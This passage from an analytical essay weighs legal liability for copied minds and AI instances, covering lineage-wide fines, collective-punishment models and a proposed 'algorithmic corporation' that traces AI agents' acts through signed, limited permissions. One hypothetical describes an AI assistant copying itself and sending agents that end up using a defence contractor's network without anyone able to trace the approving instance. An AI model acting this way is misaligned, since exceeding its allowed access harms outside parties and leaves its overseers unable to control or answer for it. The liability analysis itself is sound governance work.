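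Small sub-lineages keep that stake large. If a lineage of a thousand divides into a hundred groups of ten, and each group is liable only for its own members, there are 4,500 pairs of copies to consider instead of 499,500. Each copy's share of the saving from a check returns to $1,000. Copies could also be allowed to choose their groups, as villagers do when they borrow together. They would have little basis for choosing just after a fork, but later a copy's refusal to share a group with another might be a useful warning. Chief pledges could often pay their lord to remove a man from the tithing, presumably a troublemaker. But copies whom nobody trusts could end up in groups together, with no one honest to watch them.

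### How large the liable group should be

A small group may be unable to pay the fine. If each copy can afford at most $20,000, a fine of $1,000,000 requires at least 50 copies. In the earlier example, a copy has a selfish reason to monitor only if there are fewer than 2,000 copies. A group of 50 to 1,999 copies can therefore pay the fine, and its members still have a selfish reason to monitor.

There may be no group size that is both large enough to pay the fine and small enough for the copies to monitor each other voluntarily. In this simple model, such a size exists only if a check costs less than the most a copy can pay, multiplied by how much the check reduces the chance of a fine. Here that is $20,000 times 1%, or $200. If a proper check costs $500, every group large enough to pay is too large to monitor itself voluntarily. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it raises the minimum and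 maximum sizes by the same proportion.

Forking makes this worse because it divides the same money among more people. If the accountant has $200,000 in savings, ten copies start with $20,000 each, a thousand with $200 each and a million with 20 cents each. On the day of the fork, a client can recover no more from a million copies than from ten. With $200 per copy, no group size works unless a check costs less than $2. A law meant to compensate victims may therefore have to require savings or insurance before it allows a mind to make many copies.

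The model that Dillbary and Miceli develop in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* treats the size of the punished group as something the enforcer chooses. When fines cost nothing to impose and the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, deterrence is right if

people fined × fine per person = suspects × harm

The earlier example of 200 protesters and $500 of damage follows this rule. The limit on what people can pay then determines how small the group can be. If each protester can pay only $400, fining all 200 still deters too little.

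The answer changes when punishing innocent people counts as a cost. Suppose the enforcer fines 50 suspects $500 each, and there is a 50% chance that the offender is among them. A potential offender expects to pay $250. If the enforcer instead fines 25 suspects $1,000 each, a 25% chance of including the offender gives the same deterrence at the same cost to innocent people. Investigators eliminate the least likely suspects first, so halving the group normally reduces the chance of including the offender by less than half. The enforcer can therefore reach 25% with less investigation. The same reasoning applies to each smaller group, until only one person is left or each member pays the largest fine they can bear.

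A punished group of ten that has a 70% chance of including the offender still contains 9.3 innocent people on average.

This model favours small groups of copies, but Dillbary and Miceli explicitly set aside the main argument for lineage liability, which is that collective liability can draw information out of a group. Their model also concerns offenders whom the enforcer can't identify, whereas everybody may know that copy seven took the money, since only she had access to the account. In that case the client's problem is that copy seven can't repay it. The model fits better when a copy commits a fraud under another copy's name. The suspects then share a face, a voice and a memory of the same passwords, so only facts about where each copy was and what she had access to would narrow the group.

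### Counting minds that copy, split and merge

All of these calculations depend on the number of copies, which may be hard to determine. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the instance that approved the connection.

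The law has two problems identifying AI agents. It must connect each action to a human who can answer for it, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It must also divide the mass of models, instances and subagents into lasting agents with coherent goals, which they call thick identity. They think the law needs both, because human owners can't foresee or supervise every decision their agents make, and a penalty influences an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals.

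Two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate why goals matter. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna. Punishing Anna then has no effect on Betty, and the law should treat them as separate. Suppose instead that each twin is satisfied if either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. The law should treat them as one agent and punish both.

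This reason for group liability doesn't depend on monitoring. Penalizing all the members works because it harms their shared goal, even if none of them could have known about the wrong. It also makes liability depend on common goals rather than common descent. Many goals are indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend does it. The ten accountants probably have many such goals, like keeping their own jobs and homes, so the example of the twins mostly supports treating them separately. A swarm of instances working on one task for one user is closer to a single agent.

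Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that avoids counting the members. An A-corp would be a legal person with identified human owners, run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI with the company's master cryptographic key could act for it and give other AIs limited permissions. For example, it might let one instance inspect network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. Since every act would carry a digital signature, investigators could trace it through the chain of permissions to the company and its owners. The company could not escape liability by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its instructions.

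An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need for their goals. Whoever holds its master key would therefore have a reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to audit the rest. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like coherent agents that respond to liability.

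The keyholder's main advantage for monitoring is that its plans depend on the whole fund, not a millionth of it. If a check that costs $5 saves the company $10,000, the keyholder should make it no matter how many copies the company runs. Limited permissions also restrain copies better than persuasion does, because a copy that can spend only $100 can't take $90,000. The keyholder is in effect a chief pledge who also controls everyone's access to the money.

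The proposal depends on keyholders being able to judge which AIs share their goals. Arbel and colleagues point to evidence that models can examine their own internal states, but later experiments on self-knowledge have given mixed results. They also acknowledge that an AI that knows its own goals still knows little about the goals of a copy with a different prompt, such as one told to book a flight to Copenhagen instead of Istanbul. If keyholders judge badly, the bad companies may eventually fail, but only after their victims discover there is no money left. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could make them pay more if they had given the company too little capital.

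An A-corp would also suit emulated people less well than AI instances. It works partly because the law would not recognise the AIs inside it as separate persons. The accountants could form a partnership with the same keys and limited permissions, but each would presumably keep her own legal rights and be free to leave.

### Who should pay

The candidates differ in what they know, what they can do and how much of the saving they would keep.

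| Who pays | What they know | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole lineage | Old habits and secrets, but little about most copies' present lives | Persuade and pay for audits | Each member gains little from monitoring a large lineage |
| Recent forks only | Habits that are still similar, and some current circumstances | Persuade and report | They may be few and poor, and share the offender's blind spots |
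| The host company | Logs and, if the law allows, internal states | Inspect, restrict access and pause | Privacy, and a reason to turn risky customers away |
| An AI model's developer | Results of tests on many instances | Retrain or withdraw the model | It can't supervise every decision |

Making a whole lineage liable is easiest to justify when the lineage is small and young. In a lineage of a million, a copy who forked from an offender's branch thirty years ago has no useful knowledge of the offender and no practical way to stop her. That copy can contribute only money, which insurance could provide instead.

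Limiting liability to recent forks matches it more closely to what copies know about each other. Suppose every copy splits in two once a year. After ten years the lineage has 1,024 members, but only three others have forked from copy seven within the past two years. In the earlier decay model, copies kept their advantage over an outsider for roughly that long. If each of the three can pay $20,000, the client recovers $60,000 of the $90,000. A copy can also decide whether to accept this risk each time she forks, so the rule comes closer to consent than one that covers distant relatives. But if a lineage makes a million copies in one day, all of them are recent forks, and each member's incentive to monitor is again close to zero. A rule based on time would therefore also need a limit on group size.

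A host company has no free-rider problem, because it would keep the whole $10,000 saving from a $5 check. It can also pause copy seven without persuading her, and it may see patterns across many lineages. How much it knows depends on privacy law, since a host that can't read logs or internal states may know less than a recent fork. A language model's developer is sometimes also its host, and it can correct a fault in every instance at once. A firm that scanned the accountant's brain years ago may have no contact with her copies.

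Liability for the host should not replace liability for the wrongdoer. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only the principals of AI agents liable to holding Wal-Mart, but not the employee, liable for an employee's murderous rampage. Wal-Mart could prevent some crimes by choosing and supervising its staff better, but the employee directly controls whether to commit this one.

Copies would still pay for much of a host's liability through higher fees. If the host charged every member of a lineage the same extra $1,800 a year, a copy in a large lineage would again gain almost nothing by checking on the others. If the host instead based each copy's fee on her own record and the precautions she accepted, copy seven would have a reason to agree to a second signature on transfers, even if no other copy was watching her.
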